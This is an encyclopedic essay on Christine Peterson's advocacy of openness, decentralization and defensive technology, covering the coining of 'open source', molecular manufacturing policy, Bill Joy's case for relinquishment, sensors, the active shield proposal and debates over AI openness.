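# Christine Peterson on openness, decentralization and defensive technology

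## Christine Peterson's work and the technologies at issue

Christine Peterson is an American writer and lecturer on emerging technologies. In 1986 she co-founded the Foresight Institute, a small California nonprofit that studies the benefits and dangers of nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and other future technologies. Outside that field she is best known for proposing the term "open source" in 1998 for software whose code anyone may inspect, use and change. Her advice on dangerous technologies has changed little in decades. She favours developing them in the open, spreading control over them among many parties, and funding defences early, and she opposes secret programmes, bans, and any plan that leaves a single party in charge. She made this case first about nanotechnology and later, mostly with co-authors, about advanced AI.

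### From space settlement to the Foresight Institute

Peterson grew up in New York State and earned a bachelor's degree in chemistry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Her first cause was space settlement. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2017), *Christine Peterson on the ’80s futurist movement*, she recalled that young environmentalists were worried about overpopulation and scarce resources, and that some of them saw space colonies as a way to reduce the burden on the Earth. The L5 Society, a young and idealistic group, campaigned for free-standing settlements that would rotate to create gravity. The plan failed because space settlement required huge spending before it returned anything, and the American space programme was faltering. Many of the activists, by then around thirty, moved to nanotechnology, which is based on chemistry and so needs far less money to start.

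The idea behind that move came from Eric Drexler, a fellow undergraduate at MIT. Living cells build things with molecular machines, and Drexler concluded that engineers could design artificial machines to do similar work better. Peterson knew enough chemistry to assess the proposal and saw no chemical law that it broke. She then spent about five years in a job she took purely for the money, and used her earnings to make sure that Drexler's book on the subject, *Engines of Creation* (1986), got written. She commented on the text but did not write it. Foresight also began in 1986.

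Peterson and Drexler, her husband at the time, could have gone into a laboratory instead of publicizing the technology. She told Wiblin that they expected it to have enormous consequences once it matured, including military ones, and wanted other people to know about it "so that we aren't alone in this". When Wiblin asked whether some of this early work had been wasted, since the technology had still not arrived, she answered that nobody can know, because we can't see what would have happened without it.

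At Foresight, Peterson edited the newsletter, ran research conferences and served as executive director and later president. *Unbounding the Future* (Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, 1991) is a popular account of nanotechnology and its possible abuses. The Bootstrap Institute's biography *Christine L. Peterson* (2000) describes two of her projects. She had managed the development of CritSuite, a free program for attaching comments to any web page, which Foresight hoped would improve public argument about complex technologies. She was also planning a book on openness as a condition of success in self-organizing systems, from software to businesses and, ideally, governments. AI later took up more of her work. She has advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, and by 2017 Foresight was expanding its own AI programme.

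### How "open source" got its name

In late 1997 Foresight held weekly meetings on computer security because its staff thought that neither nanotechnology nor AI could be safe while running on unreliable code. They had settled on "free software" as a promising remedy. The programmer Richard Stallman and others used that name for programs that users are free to study, change and share.

In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, Peterson (2018) writes that the problem with the term "free software" was that newcomers thought "free" referred to price. People who knew the term would then explain that they meant "free as in freedom, not free as in beer", which moved the conversation from software to the price of beer.

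An opportunity came when Netscape decided to release the source code of its web browser, one of the leading browsers at the time. Eric Raymond, a prominent advocate of free software, came to California to help, and on 2 February 1998 Foresight hosted a strategy meeting at its office in Los Altos. Everyone there still used the old terms. Over the next few days Peterson thought of "open source software" and tried it on at least four people. Drexler, the computer scientist Mark S. Miller and the Linux programmer Todd Anderson liked it. A friend in public relations thought the word "open" was overused, and Peterson agreed in principle but had no better idea.

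Peterson was not a programmer and had little standing among programmers, so she did not propose the term "open source" herself. At a second meeting, on 5 February at VA Research, Anderson used it while talking about something else. A few minutes later another participant used it, apparently without noticing. When the group discussed names, Anderson argued for "open source" and Raymond backed it over "free software" and "sourceware". By the end of the month Netscape and the publisher O'Reilly & Associates had both adopted the term. In April a gathering that O'Reilly had announced as the "Freeware Summit" became the "Open Source Summit".

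Other accounts differ on details. The Open Source Initiative (2006), the body that maintains the official definition of open source, also credits Peterson with suggesting the term but dates the meeting to 3 February. Foresight's own anniversary essay, *The Two Words That Changed Software*, at one point places the coinage in the weekly meetings of 1997, which conflicts with Peterson's recollection that the phrase came to her between two meetings in February. Her account is more reliable on this, since Raymond, who was at the meeting, wrote beneath her article that it matched his memory "in every respect".

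A more serious challenge to her priority came from a reader. Peterson had written that she knew of no confirmed use of the phrase for software before 1998, and the reader replied with a 1996 announcement in which the company Caldera described an "open source code model" for its version of the DOS operating system. So others had put the words together earlier, but they had not made them the name of a movement. openpath.quest's *something big happened in 1998* (2025) charts usage in books and other records and finds only a handful of earlier instances, followed by a steep rise once the Open Source Initiative existed.

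The motive for the change is also less simple than Peterson's account suggests. She insists that the Foresight discussions concerned only the old name's lack of clarity, never its politics. The Open Source Initiative says that people at the strategy session wanted a label distinct from the philosophical and political one, and Raymond liked the new term partly because it was "ideologically neutral". Both accounts are probably right, but about different meetings. The Open Source Initiative's *Should we celebrate the anniversary of open source?* describes the launch as a marketing programme for an idea already fifteen years old. Peterson herself calls the phrase "a small contribution" and gives most of the credit for its spread to Raymond and Tim O'Reilly.

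### Molecular manufacturing

"Nanotechnology" now covers both sunscreen ingredients and hypothetical factories the size of a microwave oven, and Peterson's warnings concern only the factories. She distinguished near-term from advanced nanotechnology in testimony to the House Committee on Science on 9 April 2003. Near-term nanotechnology means almost any technology much smaller than microtechnology, such as nanoparticles. These products may affect health and the environment and deserve study, but she expected their effects on society to be modest. Advanced nanotechnology, or molecular manufacturing, means building large products with every atom in a designed place. Chemists can already get atomic precision in molecules, and engineers can build large complex objects, but nobody can yet do both at once.

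Peterson described the machinery as a factory at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre), where conveyor belts and robotic arms bring molecular parts together and bond them. Earlier, in *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had imagined swarms of microscopic "assemblers", some able to copy themselves. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, later analysis by Drexler and others showed that such swarms would be far from the most efficient design. The newer design is a desktop machine that would take in pure industrial chemicals and put out finished goods.

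A finer scale appears in Peterson, Miller and Duettmann's *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), which borrows four levels from work by Drexler and Dennis Pamlin:

- **Level 1** takes in ordinary chemical synthesis, nanomaterials, biotechnology and nanolithography, the patterning of surfaces at nanometre scale.
- **Level 2** adds large molecules that assemble themselves with atomic precision, and mechanical tools that can move matter with the same precision.
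- **Level 3** consists of molecular machine systems that make things, whether on biological models or mechanical ones.
- **Level 4** is atomically precise manufacturing at high throughput, which is to say molecular manufacturing.

Today's nanomaterials are at Level 1. The three authors expect the more substantial risks only at Level 4, which they placed "decades in the future". In 1996 Foresight set up a $250,000 prize for building both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device, and some twenty years later it remained unclaimed.

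In 2003, people disagreed about whether Level 4 was possible. At the hearing Vicki Colvin, a chemist who worked on nanoparticles, told the committee that most academic researchers in the field saw substantial problems with the self-replicating machines that some people forecast. Peterson agreed that molecular manufacturing was highly controversial, but replied that in more than twenty years of looking she had found no "substantive technical argument" against it. She asked Congress to have unbiased physicists hear both sides. Her answer counts somewhat against the claim that the idea is impossible, but it is much weaker evidence about timing, since a design can break no physical law and still take a century to build. She also cited estimates that a focused, well-funded project could reach the goal in ten to fifteen years, but no such project had begun, so the estimates were never tested.

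### Artificial general intelligence

Peterson and her two co-authors use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for AI that exceeds human intelligence in all intellectual tasks. Many writers use the term for AI that only equals human intelligence, and call anything beyond that "superintelligence". Peterson and her co-authors treat the two as one because they think an AI at the human level would probably soon pass it. Readers who doubt this can read their "AGI" as "superintelligence".

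They also pair each distant technology with a nearer one. Biotechnology uses the kinds of molecular machines that evolution produced, so its dangers are a subset of those of advanced nanotechnology. Today's cyber attacks are a small subset of what an AGI could carry out. A world safe from the larger danger would therefore be safe from the smaller one. The reverse does not hold, and they do not claim it does. They argue for starting with viruses and hackers because the work is useful now and because it teaches methods and builds institutions that the later problems will need.

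### Which dangers come first

Peterson's ranking of the dangers has changed twice. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described an accident in which self-copying machines might escape and consume the living world. This scenario, which became known as "gray goo", made nanotechnology notorious. Peterson told Wiblin that "in the early days, we were looking at accident scenarios". She said these remained conceivable, but that "the real issue is deliberate abuse", and gave the example of "very smart, very targeted" weapons.

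As early as 1991, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit wrote in the chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* that "the chief danger of nanotechnology isn't accidents, but abuse". They argued that a runaway replicator, able to live in the wild, would have to make all its parts from whatever it found there, as bacteria do. Such a machine would be much harder to design than one fed with prepared chemicals, and a factory would gain nothing from it. They compared it to a car that forages for fuel in the forest. An accident could make a machine crash, they reasoned, but would not give it elaborate new abilities. A rule against making replicators that can run on an abundant natural compound would therefore prevent most of the trouble.

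The argument works against carelessness but not malice, because a person who wants a dangerous replicator will ignore the rule. In 1991 Peterson and her coauthors wrote that if anyone were free to build anything, someone would eventually release such a machine, "if only out of sheer spite". They worried more then about governments than about terrorists, who had not destroyed a city even with nerve gas, a simpler weapon. In 2003 Peterson put terrorism and other deliberate abuse at the top of her list, and named three forms it might take: very fast production of conventional weapons, surveillance of whole populations with nanoscale sensors, and new weapons resembling "smart" chemical ones.

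Peterson's second change of view was about whether nanotechnology or AI would arrive first. In the 1980s and 1990s, she told Wiblin, people around Foresight debated the question, and "it really wasn't clear". By 2017 she thought most people expected AI to come first, and she agreed. She reasoned that AI was already extremely profitable long before it was general, and that it was attracting a great deal of money and talent from around the world. Foresight had just brought together most of the main AI risk groups for a workshop, where some participants saw a real chance of AGI within ten years, though they thought a later date more likely.

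This is a report of informed opinion, and Peterson and colleagues warned in the same year against relying on any date because published estimates differed by a factor of ten or more. They argued that a safety strategy should work whether AGI came early or late. The order in which the technologies arrive matters more than the date, because if AGI comes first, molecular manufacturing will appear in a world that AGI has already changed, and plans drawn up for nanotechnology in 1991 or 2003 will need revising. Peterson accepted this, saying that before anyone can think usefully about nanotechnology, "you have to fix the AGI problem, and we're nowhere near that".

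### The main texts and their authors

Peterson's views are spread over three decades of books, talks and papers, and she wrote several of the most important ones with other people.

| Year | Text | Authorship |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | *Unbounding the Future*, a popular book on nanotechnology | Drexler and Peterson, with Pergamit |
| 2003 | Testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives on molecular manufacturing | Peterson alone |
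| 2008–2010 | Talks on sensing and surveillance | Peterson alone |
| 2017 | *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper on decentralized approaches to safety | Peterson, Miller and Duettmann |
| 2017 | Podcast interview with Wiblin | Peterson, answering questions |
| 2022 | *Gaming the Future*, a book on cooperation and advanced technology | Duettmann, Miller and Peterson |

Peterson's name comes first on the 2017 paper, but its technical claims about software rest mainly on Miller's authority. She told Wiblin that Allison Duettmann, then new to Foresight's staff, wanted to learn what Miller knew about computer security and its bearing on AI. Miller, who worked on security at Google, had no time to write but could spare a few hours to talk, so Peterson and Duettmann interviewed him and turned the transcripts into a paper. Peterson calls Miller "the most technical co-author", and when Wiblin asked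 how anyone could prove a program secure, she answered "as a non-programmer". The paper is still good evidence of what Peterson endorses. She speaks with more independence on molecular manufacturing, where she has a chemist's training and a long record of her own.

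## Openness against secrecy and relinquishment

Peterson argued that openness was a better policy than having a government develop a dangerous technology in secret, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, or having governments agree not to develop it at all. When she testified to Congress in 2003, the best-known advocate of giving up such technologies was Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems.

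### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy (2000) set out his fears in an essay for the magazine *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He had spoken at Foresight's first nanotechnology conference in 1989, but physicists then convinced him that the technology would not work any time soon. In 1999 he learned that electronics made from single molecules had become practical, went back to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, and decided that the dangers were much greater than Drexler had thought.

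He worried most about self-replication. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might all produce things that copy themselves, so a single accident or malicious release could keep growing on its own. He also thought the knowledge would be hard to contain. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, and anyone could copy the ideas, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, from materials that required mining and refining.

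Joy considered defences and rejected them. Drexler had proposed an "active shield", a system that would detect and stop attacks made with molecular machines. Joy replied that the shield might attack the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack the body, and that no shield would be ready in time. He concluded that the only alternative was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

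Joy's precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally because they would take an enormous effort to create and hostile states and terrorists could then easily duplicate them. Joy admitted that a ban on commercial technologies would be harder to verify. Inspectors would need access to companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would have to report violations even if they suffered for it. So Joy also wanted a kind of openness, since he would have opened laboratories to inspection while closing off the research itself.

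### Peterson's case against delay

Peterson gave her fullest answer to proposals like Joy's at the House Committee on Science hearing *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), though she did not name him. She called bans and moratoria understandable, but said that people had examined the idea more than a decade earlier and rejected it as infeasible. She cited *Engines of Creation* for this, so the people who had rejected it were nanotechnology's own advocates. Her case therefore depends on the reasons she went on to give.

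She first pointed out that research was already international. Governments and companies in many countries were paying for nanotechnology, and she told the committee to watch China, where the last figure she had seen was $300 million. Chinese scientists cost less to employ, so the money would go further there. But this spending was on nanotechnology in general. Colvin, the nanoparticle chemist on the panel, pointed out that the official goals of the American programme did not include self-replicating machines. Peterson herself said that disagreement about whether molecular manufacturing was feasible was blocking both a decision to pursue it and the money for it. She had shown that many countries could enter a race for molecular manufacturing, but she had not shown that any had done so.

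She also argued that if law-abiding countries stopped developing the technology, others would take the lead. She said the democracies had no natural monopoly on it. Other countries had cheaper scientists and sometimes ignored patents, and fewer talented people were moving to the United States. In her view, failing to develop it would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

This is a good argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that binds everyone and that inspectors can check. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, draft safety rules that grew out of a 1999 workshop, argued that a ban that worked perfectly might remove the danger, but one that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology in the hands of the 0.01 percent who evaded it. A later version, Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), countered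 Joy's precedent, the biological weapons treaty, by saying that countries were violating it on a massive scale almost from the start.

Part of Joy's argument still holds. Whether or not other states cheated, the United States had a reason not to create weapons that others could copy. But a country that gives up germ weapons loses very little, while one that gave up molecular manufacturing would lose whatever medicine and clean production the technology could offer. Peterson added that a delay might hurt poor countries more than the United States.

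The last premise in Peterson's testimony was that a project aimed at molecular manufacturing in 2003 would have to be large, so other countries could monitor it fairly easily. As laboratory tools improved around the world, later projects could move faster and be carried out in places that are hard to watch, so delay might make the world less safe.

This premise is in tension with the argument that bans fail because a few people cheat. If only a large project can succeed, a small group of cheats cannot, and a ban is easiest to enforce now. Peterson's best reply is that the tools keep improving even if nobody is aiming at molecular manufacturing. A ban on large projects would work only until small ones became possible, and a longer-lasting ban would also have to cover much ordinary research.

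The disagreement is then about what people would do with the years gained by a ban. Joy hoped for a worldwide discussion about which technologies to give up. The institute posted a reply to Joy by Glenn Reynolds, a Foresight board member, under the title *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*. Reynolds thought that dangerous uses might have the advantage early on, but that mature technology could probably contain them. In his view, limits on research might slow the protective uses and so lengthen the "window of vulnerability". His argument holds only if defence eventually overtakes attack, which Joy denied.

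Size also doesn't guarantee visibility. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was both huge and secret. Joy noted that it continued after Germany's defeat had removed its original purpose, which he attributed largely to momentum. Outsiders can easily watch a large project only if its hosts let them, and even then they may be unable to stop it.

### One project, open to inspection

Peterson gave the committee a remedy for each danger she listed. For deliberate abuse, she proposed an open, international research programme with "broad cooperation by the democracies", alongside a project to verify arms control. Governments would also improve their existing procedures for controlling chemical weapons.

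Her ideas about intellectual property addressed the risk that molecular manufacturing would be too expensive for most people, rather than the threat of terrorism. She wanted to discourage patents on basic machine parts such as gears, bearings and simple motors, which she compared to an alphabet that everyone needs in order to write. She also suggested "open source"-style terms for publicly funded research. She had proposed the phrase "open source" for software five years earlier and was now applying it to hardware. She cited a paper by Bryan Bruns, which Linux Today's *Two on Open Source Nanotechnology* quotes. Bruns reasoned that open source methods might make the results of nanotechnology research more reliable and accessible, because software plays a prominent part in that research.

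Peterson was not against regulation. She expected voluntary safety rules to gradually become requirements, as they had in biotechnology. As for abuse, she said the arms control problems would resemble those of chemical and biological weapons, "which means they are very difficult".

Peterson's plan was open but not decentralized. She thought the safest course might be one fast, well-funded project in a place where all interested parties could watch it closely. Inspectors can cover one site more easily than a hundred, but whoever ran that site would be the first to have the technology. Peterson did not tell the committee who that should be or what would happen when the project succeeded. Later, writing with Miller and Duettmann about AI, she opposed plans that leave one party in charge.

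Her argument has a second gap. She wanted the democracies to get there first because coming second would be "militarily disastrous", but an open programme that publishes its results also gives them to the countries it is trying to beat. She could have said that outsiders may inspect the project without receiving its designs, though the programme would then be much less open than it sounds.

### What happened after 2003

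In February 2005 the National Academy of Sciences held a workshop on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. This was close to the review by physicists that Peterson had asked Congress for. In 2007 supporters of molecular manufacturing launched a technology roadmap at a conference, which one of the speakers described in *Productive Nanosystems* (2007).

The large project never happened, and by 2018, the end of the ten to fifteen years she had cited, nobody had built a molecular factory. Estimates had also grown longer. In 2006 Jacobstein wrote that such systems might take more than a decade to develop and mature, and in 2017 Peterson and her co-authors put the technology decades away.

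Without the project, the forecast went untested, but the warning about delay was tested to some extent. The democracies did not pursue molecular manufacturing in earnest for fifteen years, and no rival used the time to take the lead. That counts against the urgency of her argument in 2003, although the logic might still apply to a technology that is closer to working. Joy's timing was no better, since he thought the decisive breakthrough was quite likely by 2020.

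### What should be open

"Open" can refer to a design, a laboratory, a set of records or a decision, and someone can favour openness for one of these and not another. In a 2010 talk, Peterson asked her audience to separate what must be open, what may be open and what must not be.

Peterson's example was electronic voting. The public needs to know how a voting machine's software and hardware work, because otherwise nobody outside the manufacturer can check the count. The manufacturer only has to disclose the code, not make it fully open source, which would let other people change and reuse it. But the record of how each citizen voted must stay secret.

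The same questions apply to molecular manufacturing, and the answers in Foresight's guidelines are hard to reconcile with an open programme. Under version 3.7, published in 2000, anyone could have the finished products as long as they met the guidelines, but developers were to restrict the ability to develop molecular manufacturing systems, "whenever possible, to responsible actors" who had agreed to follow the rules. Developers were also to encrypt the instructions for their machines and take security measures against the unplanned spread of designs.

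Peterson, Drexler and Miller were among the twelve participants in the workshop that produced the first draft of the guidelines. The guidelines are a group compromise, and Jacobstein later wrote that few participants were likely to agree with all of them. Still, Peterson recommended the draft guidelines to Congress as a response to the danger of accidents, in the same testimony in which she asked for open-source-style terms. The guidelines and those terms are compatible if developers publish the basic parts and withhold the designs of complete systems, though she did not make that distinction herself.

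In version 4 of its guidelines, from October 2004, the Foresight Institute narrowed the restriction to systems that can replicate themselves. By then Drexler and Chris Phoenix had argued that factories would not need self-replicating machines, so Foresight could restrict only the most dangerous kind of manufacturing equipment. The guidelines also ruled out machines able to replicate in nature. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who testified alongside Peterson in 2003, cited this rule in *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* as an example of "relinquishment at the right level". Foresight therefore accepted relinquishment for one narrow class of machine while opposing it for the field as a whole.

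Under the narrower rule, someone must still decide who counts as responsible. Jacobstein conceded in 2006 that there were obvious difficulties in agreeing on a definition. Whoever decides becomes a gatekeeper and holds some of the power that Peterson would rather spread across many centres of control.

At the 2003 hearing, the political theorist Langdon Winner called for a different kind of openness, in which panels of ordinary citizens would examine the technology before scientists and companies had settled its direction. He noted that most of the world's six billion people knew nothing about the plans. Peterson agreed that public discussion might do more good than academic social science. But she had also told the committee that development was not optional, which implies that the public can influence how the technology arrives but has no real say over whether it does.

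### Published knowledge and attackers

The most serious objection to openness is that attackers can also read what is shared. The futurist Jamais Cascio included this objection in one of four scenarios for molecular manufacturing, which Peterson discussed in a post titled *Nanotechnology: Is decentralized control feasible?* on Foresight's website. Cascio sorted the scenarios by whether control is central or distributed and whether society is cautious or eager in using the technology.

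The scenario that combines distributed control with eager use is called "Open Source Heaven/Open Source Apocalypse" because it could have two opposite outcomes. If many people understand the technology, more of them can recognize and respond to an accident or attack. But a single angry person with the same knowledge could cause destruction without warning, from anywhere.

Cascio leaned towards the hopeful version. He had argued in *Open the Future*, a 2004 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that people who want to do harm will get these technologies however hard governments try to restrict them. Where knowledge alone is enough for an attack, it may also be enough for a defence. The worst case is a secret that leaks, because determined attackers get the information and most potential defenders do not. But Cascio also admitted that humanity would not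 last long if everyone knew how to build a device that could destroy the planet at the push of a button, and that some arguments about mature molecular manufacturing described a threat close to that level.

Peterson replied that scenarios were useful and that people should keep examining the decentralized options to "see if they can be made to work". She added that Foresight was studying whether open approaches could provide both privacy and security. Her reply sets out a reasonable research plan, but it does not answer the objection.

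Whether publication makes people safer depends on what is published. When someone reports a flaw in a program, its maker can send every user a fix, so publication can leave most people safer. Publishing a recipe for a weapon with no known defence helps attackers and almost nobody else. Kurzweil made roughly this distinction at the hearing. He supported open debate, but he did not want the genomes of the ten most dangerous pathogens on the internet, or public money spent on making common cold and flu viruses more destructive.

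Peterson's division allows for such cases, since it includes things that must not be open. But her voting example justifies secrecy on grounds of privacy, while secrecy about a dangerous design should depend on whether defenders can use the information faster than attackers can. Nobody could apply that test to molecular manufacturing in 2003, because neither the weapons nor the defences existed.

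### Openness in AI development

The same question applies to AI. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that many people are justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands. She cited a "thorough paper" by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2017. Bostrom distinguished between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and judged the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good for society.

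The long-term effects were harder to judge. Openness about safety measures and a developer's goals seemed good both for people alive now and for future generations. But Bostrom argued that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race to advanced AI closer, and so raise the chance that the winner had skipped any safety method that slowed development or reduced performance.

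Suppose one developer is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival, and a careful safety check takes six months. The developer can do the check and still finish first. If published research cuts the lead to three months, it will lose the race if it does the same check. Openness does harm here even if every developer means well and no terrorist is involved, because it takes away the spare time the leader could have used for the check.

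This objection applies differently to Peterson's 2003 plan than to Cascio's. If all the serious developers join one project, they can share everything among themselves, because there is no race for openness to tighten. But each publication would help any developers who stayed outside to catch up, leaving the project less time to spend on safety. A single project would therefore have to be inclusive as well as visible, but "cooperation by the democracies" would leave out the countries whose progress worried her most.

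Bostrom's categories also help in analysing AI models that anyone can download. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives other people a working capability. A developer can release the weights without disclosing the training data or safety research, or publish the safety research while keeping the weights private. The two decisions carry different risks. Other people can study and repair a downloaded model, but they can also retrain it for harmful purposes, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

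## Defensive technology: sensors, shields and secure computers

Attackers and defenders can read the same published design, but someone still has to pay for the defence and build it. When Wiblin asked Peterson in 2017 whether technology should advance faster or slower, she said she didn't know, although in 2003 she had warned Congress against delay. She was more confident that "in general offense is easier than defense", and she wanted more money for defensive technology in particular. She felt she had little control over the overall pace, but might influence the ratio of offence to defence.

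Peterson gave only brief reasons for thinking that attackers have the advantage. She said that defence is "inherently challenging" and that ever smaller groups can mount attacks with powerful technologies. She also agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that defenders can't easily prepare for a weapon until they know what it is. As an example of successful defence, she gave spam filtering, since spam used to fill inboxes and now mostly doesn't. She used "defence" loosely, though. By "defensive biology" she meant preventing ageing, which would not stop an engineered virus.

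If Peterson is right about offence, funding defence may narrow the gap without closing it. That possibility is a problem for Reynolds, who assumed in replying to Joy that mature defences would eventually contain attacks.

### Differential development and d/acc

Bostrom had already proposed a related principle, differential technological development, which calls for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Peterson told Wiblin she would want both if there were "some magical way" to get them, but she recommended only the second, because money can achieve it. If a researcher finds a method that mostly helps attackers, Bostrom's principle gives a reason to hold the work back, while Peterson's policy gives a reason only to fund a countermeasure.

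A later idea, d/acc, is closer to the views Peterson published with her co-authors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, coined the name, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, proposed building technologies that favour defence without giving central authorities more power. He links the two aims because he thinks free societies do well when defence is easy, whereas easy attack leads people to fight until the strongest party rules. He opposes a general slowdown, since delay does harm and whoever cheats gets ahead. But if AI became dangerous enough, he would accept a mechanism for cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

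Buterin's test is stricter than the one Peterson gave Wiblin, because a good defence controlled by a single government would pass hers but fail his. Duettmann (2024), introducing a revised version of *Gaming the Future*, wrote that the book explores many of the themes of the d/acc community. Peterson had combined defence with openness in a project on sensors long before the term d/acc existed.

### Tracking "the problem, not the people"

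In June 2009 Peterson launched Open Source Sensing, an initiative to apply open source methods to cheap sensors before governments and companies had decided how to use them. A post by destinyland, *Sensing Technology As Open Source's New Frontier*, quoted her prediction that only open source defences were likely to keep up with fast-moving offensive technologies. She compared them to open source software, which she thought dealt with computer viruses faster. One reader objected that sensors, unlike programs, cost money to make and ship, and another answered that only the design had to be open.

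In a 2010 talk, Peterson explained her rule that sensors should "track the problem, not the people". Such a sensor would detect only weapon materials, such as anthrax or sarin, and would not identify people nearby. The public could inspect its hardware and software to verify that limit. She did not want designers to include illegal drugs, because people would resist a sensor that might report them for a single molecule. She also opposed a New York City proposal to license sensor owners, claiming a "freedom to sense".

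The rule works well for a substance that almost nobody has an innocent reason to keep, but less well for general-purpose equipment. Peterson and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that preventing biological or nanotechnological attacks would require watching what small laboratories do with widely available synthesis machines. Because the materials there may be ordinary and the danger lies in what someone is making with them, a monitoring system would have to interpret people's work, which comes close to tracking the people themselves.

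### Who sees the data

Peterson and colleagues distinguished three kinds of monitoring:

- **Top-down surveillance**, in which the authorities watch everyone else. They thought this tends to lead to abuse.
- **Mutual surveillance**, in which citizens also watch the authorities. The writer David Brin advocated this in *The Transparent Society* (1998). It could hold abuses in check but would destroy privacy.
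- **Automatic monitoring with sealed data**, in which software examines the data and no human sees them unless something sets off a tripwire that everyone agreed on beforehand.

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson preferred the third kind. In the Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, chapter 7 of *Gaming the Future*, they borrowed an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. A bomb-sniffing dog signals that a bag contains explosives and reveals nothing else about its contents. Encryption might allow software to do the same, since some systems can already check whether an image shows a suspect's face without decrypting it.

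There had been one similar attempt. William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), developed a prototype called ThinThread that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The programme ended just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its eventual replacement lacked these protections. So the main obstacle in that case was institutional. A decentralized version would also be harder to build than ThinThread, which was a central system with one operator. If one watcher attacks somebody, the others can see the attack and respond, but they can't see a watcher quietly leaking private data. The three authors admit that when a system hides what it observes, it will be hard to prove that the system is not misusing that information.

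### The active shield

Sensors can raise an alarm but cannot stop an attack. For that, Peterson and colleagues turned to Drexler's active shield, and argued that defending against a nanotechnological attack is much more achievable than preventing anyone from launching one. The plan runs in five steps:

1. **Design-ahead.** Engineers simulate molecular machines, including the defences, before anyone can build them.
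2. **Publication.** They develop the shield in the open, so that rival governments can check how it works.
3. **Commitment.** All parties promise to deploy it simultaneously, as soon as construction becomes possible.
4. **Mutual watching.** Once deployed, the machines look for attacks and also monitor one another.
5. **Enforcement.** The machines take physical action against an attacker, or against any watcher that breaks the rules.

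The weak point is the promise to deploy together. Suppose two rivals have finished designs and are close to being able to build them. As an illustration, say that deploying together is worth 10 to each side, striking first is worth 6, and being struck is worth 0. A side that waits gets 10 if its rival also waits and 0 if its rival strikes, so waiting is better only if it thinks the chance of a strike is below 40 percent. Each side knows its rival is making the same calculation, which makes both more nervous and can lead to war even if neither wants it.

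Peterson and colleagues called this a "Hobbesian Trap" and saw "no simple answer". Design-ahead makes the trap worse, because a country with finished designs can act as soon as it has the factories, giving its rivals little warning. They doubted that anyone would use the design-ahead period successfully for safety. The later chapter restates the problem without offering a solution.

### A monopoly of force

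A working shield would also "create and maintain an effective monopoly of force", in the words of the 2017 paper. Political theorists often define a state by such a monopoly. Many parties would operate the shield, but they would enforce one set of rules, more uniform than any government has achieved, and nobody could opt out.

In chapter 7, the three authors write that people "should be aghast" at the amount of surveillance and enforcement involved, and that homes may not remain private. They also admit to a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". Human soldiers can refuse an illegitimate order, but robots will obey one unless someone designs them to refuse. A balanced system would also require the United States and China to give up considerable military power, and either country could deploy an unrestrained shield if it could deploy a restrained one.

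They defend the idea because they expect pervasive monitoring and robotic enforcement to arrive anyway, probably without internal controls. The Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, the closing chapter, notes that today's cooperative institutions emerged spontaneously and without central control, then lists "a physical enforcement mechanism" among its own proposals.

Peterson and her colleagues propose to guard against corruption by having the other parts of the shield combine to stop any part that misuses force. This protects against a rogue minority but not a majority. They named large blockchains such as Ethereum as perhaps the closest existing model, and Ethereum's history illustrates this weakness. In 2016 hackers took $60 million worth of its currency from a flawed program called The DAO. The Ethereum community then changed the software to create a version in which the theft had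 not happened. Peterson and her colleagues called this "a terrible precedent" because it meant that participants could override the rules afterwards. In an active shield, a similar decision could determine whom the machines attack.

Chapter 7 also makes a much more modest proposal. Every automated system able to kill people would carry a recorder, and the footage would become public after a delay. The delay could be twenty years if governments would accept nothing shorter. The recorders would not stop an attack, but countries could adopt them without first solving the first-strike problem.

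### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis challenges the whole decentralized approach. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make at home, a few people who wanted to destroy cities could have done so. Bostrom argues that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthens its ability to police individuals and govern itself globally. His extreme example of such policing is a "freedom tag", a device everyone wears that continuously uploads encrypted video and audio for machines to interpret.

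Buterin cites the freedom tag as an example of the centralized control he wants to avoid, arguing that the central authority is often the source of the risk. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson make a similar case against world government. They argue that so much power would attract people who want to abuse it and make honest officials targets for extortion. Countries that feared a global takeover might also attack to prevent it. The economist Robin Hanson adds that if a single world government destroyed itself, it could destroy civilization too.

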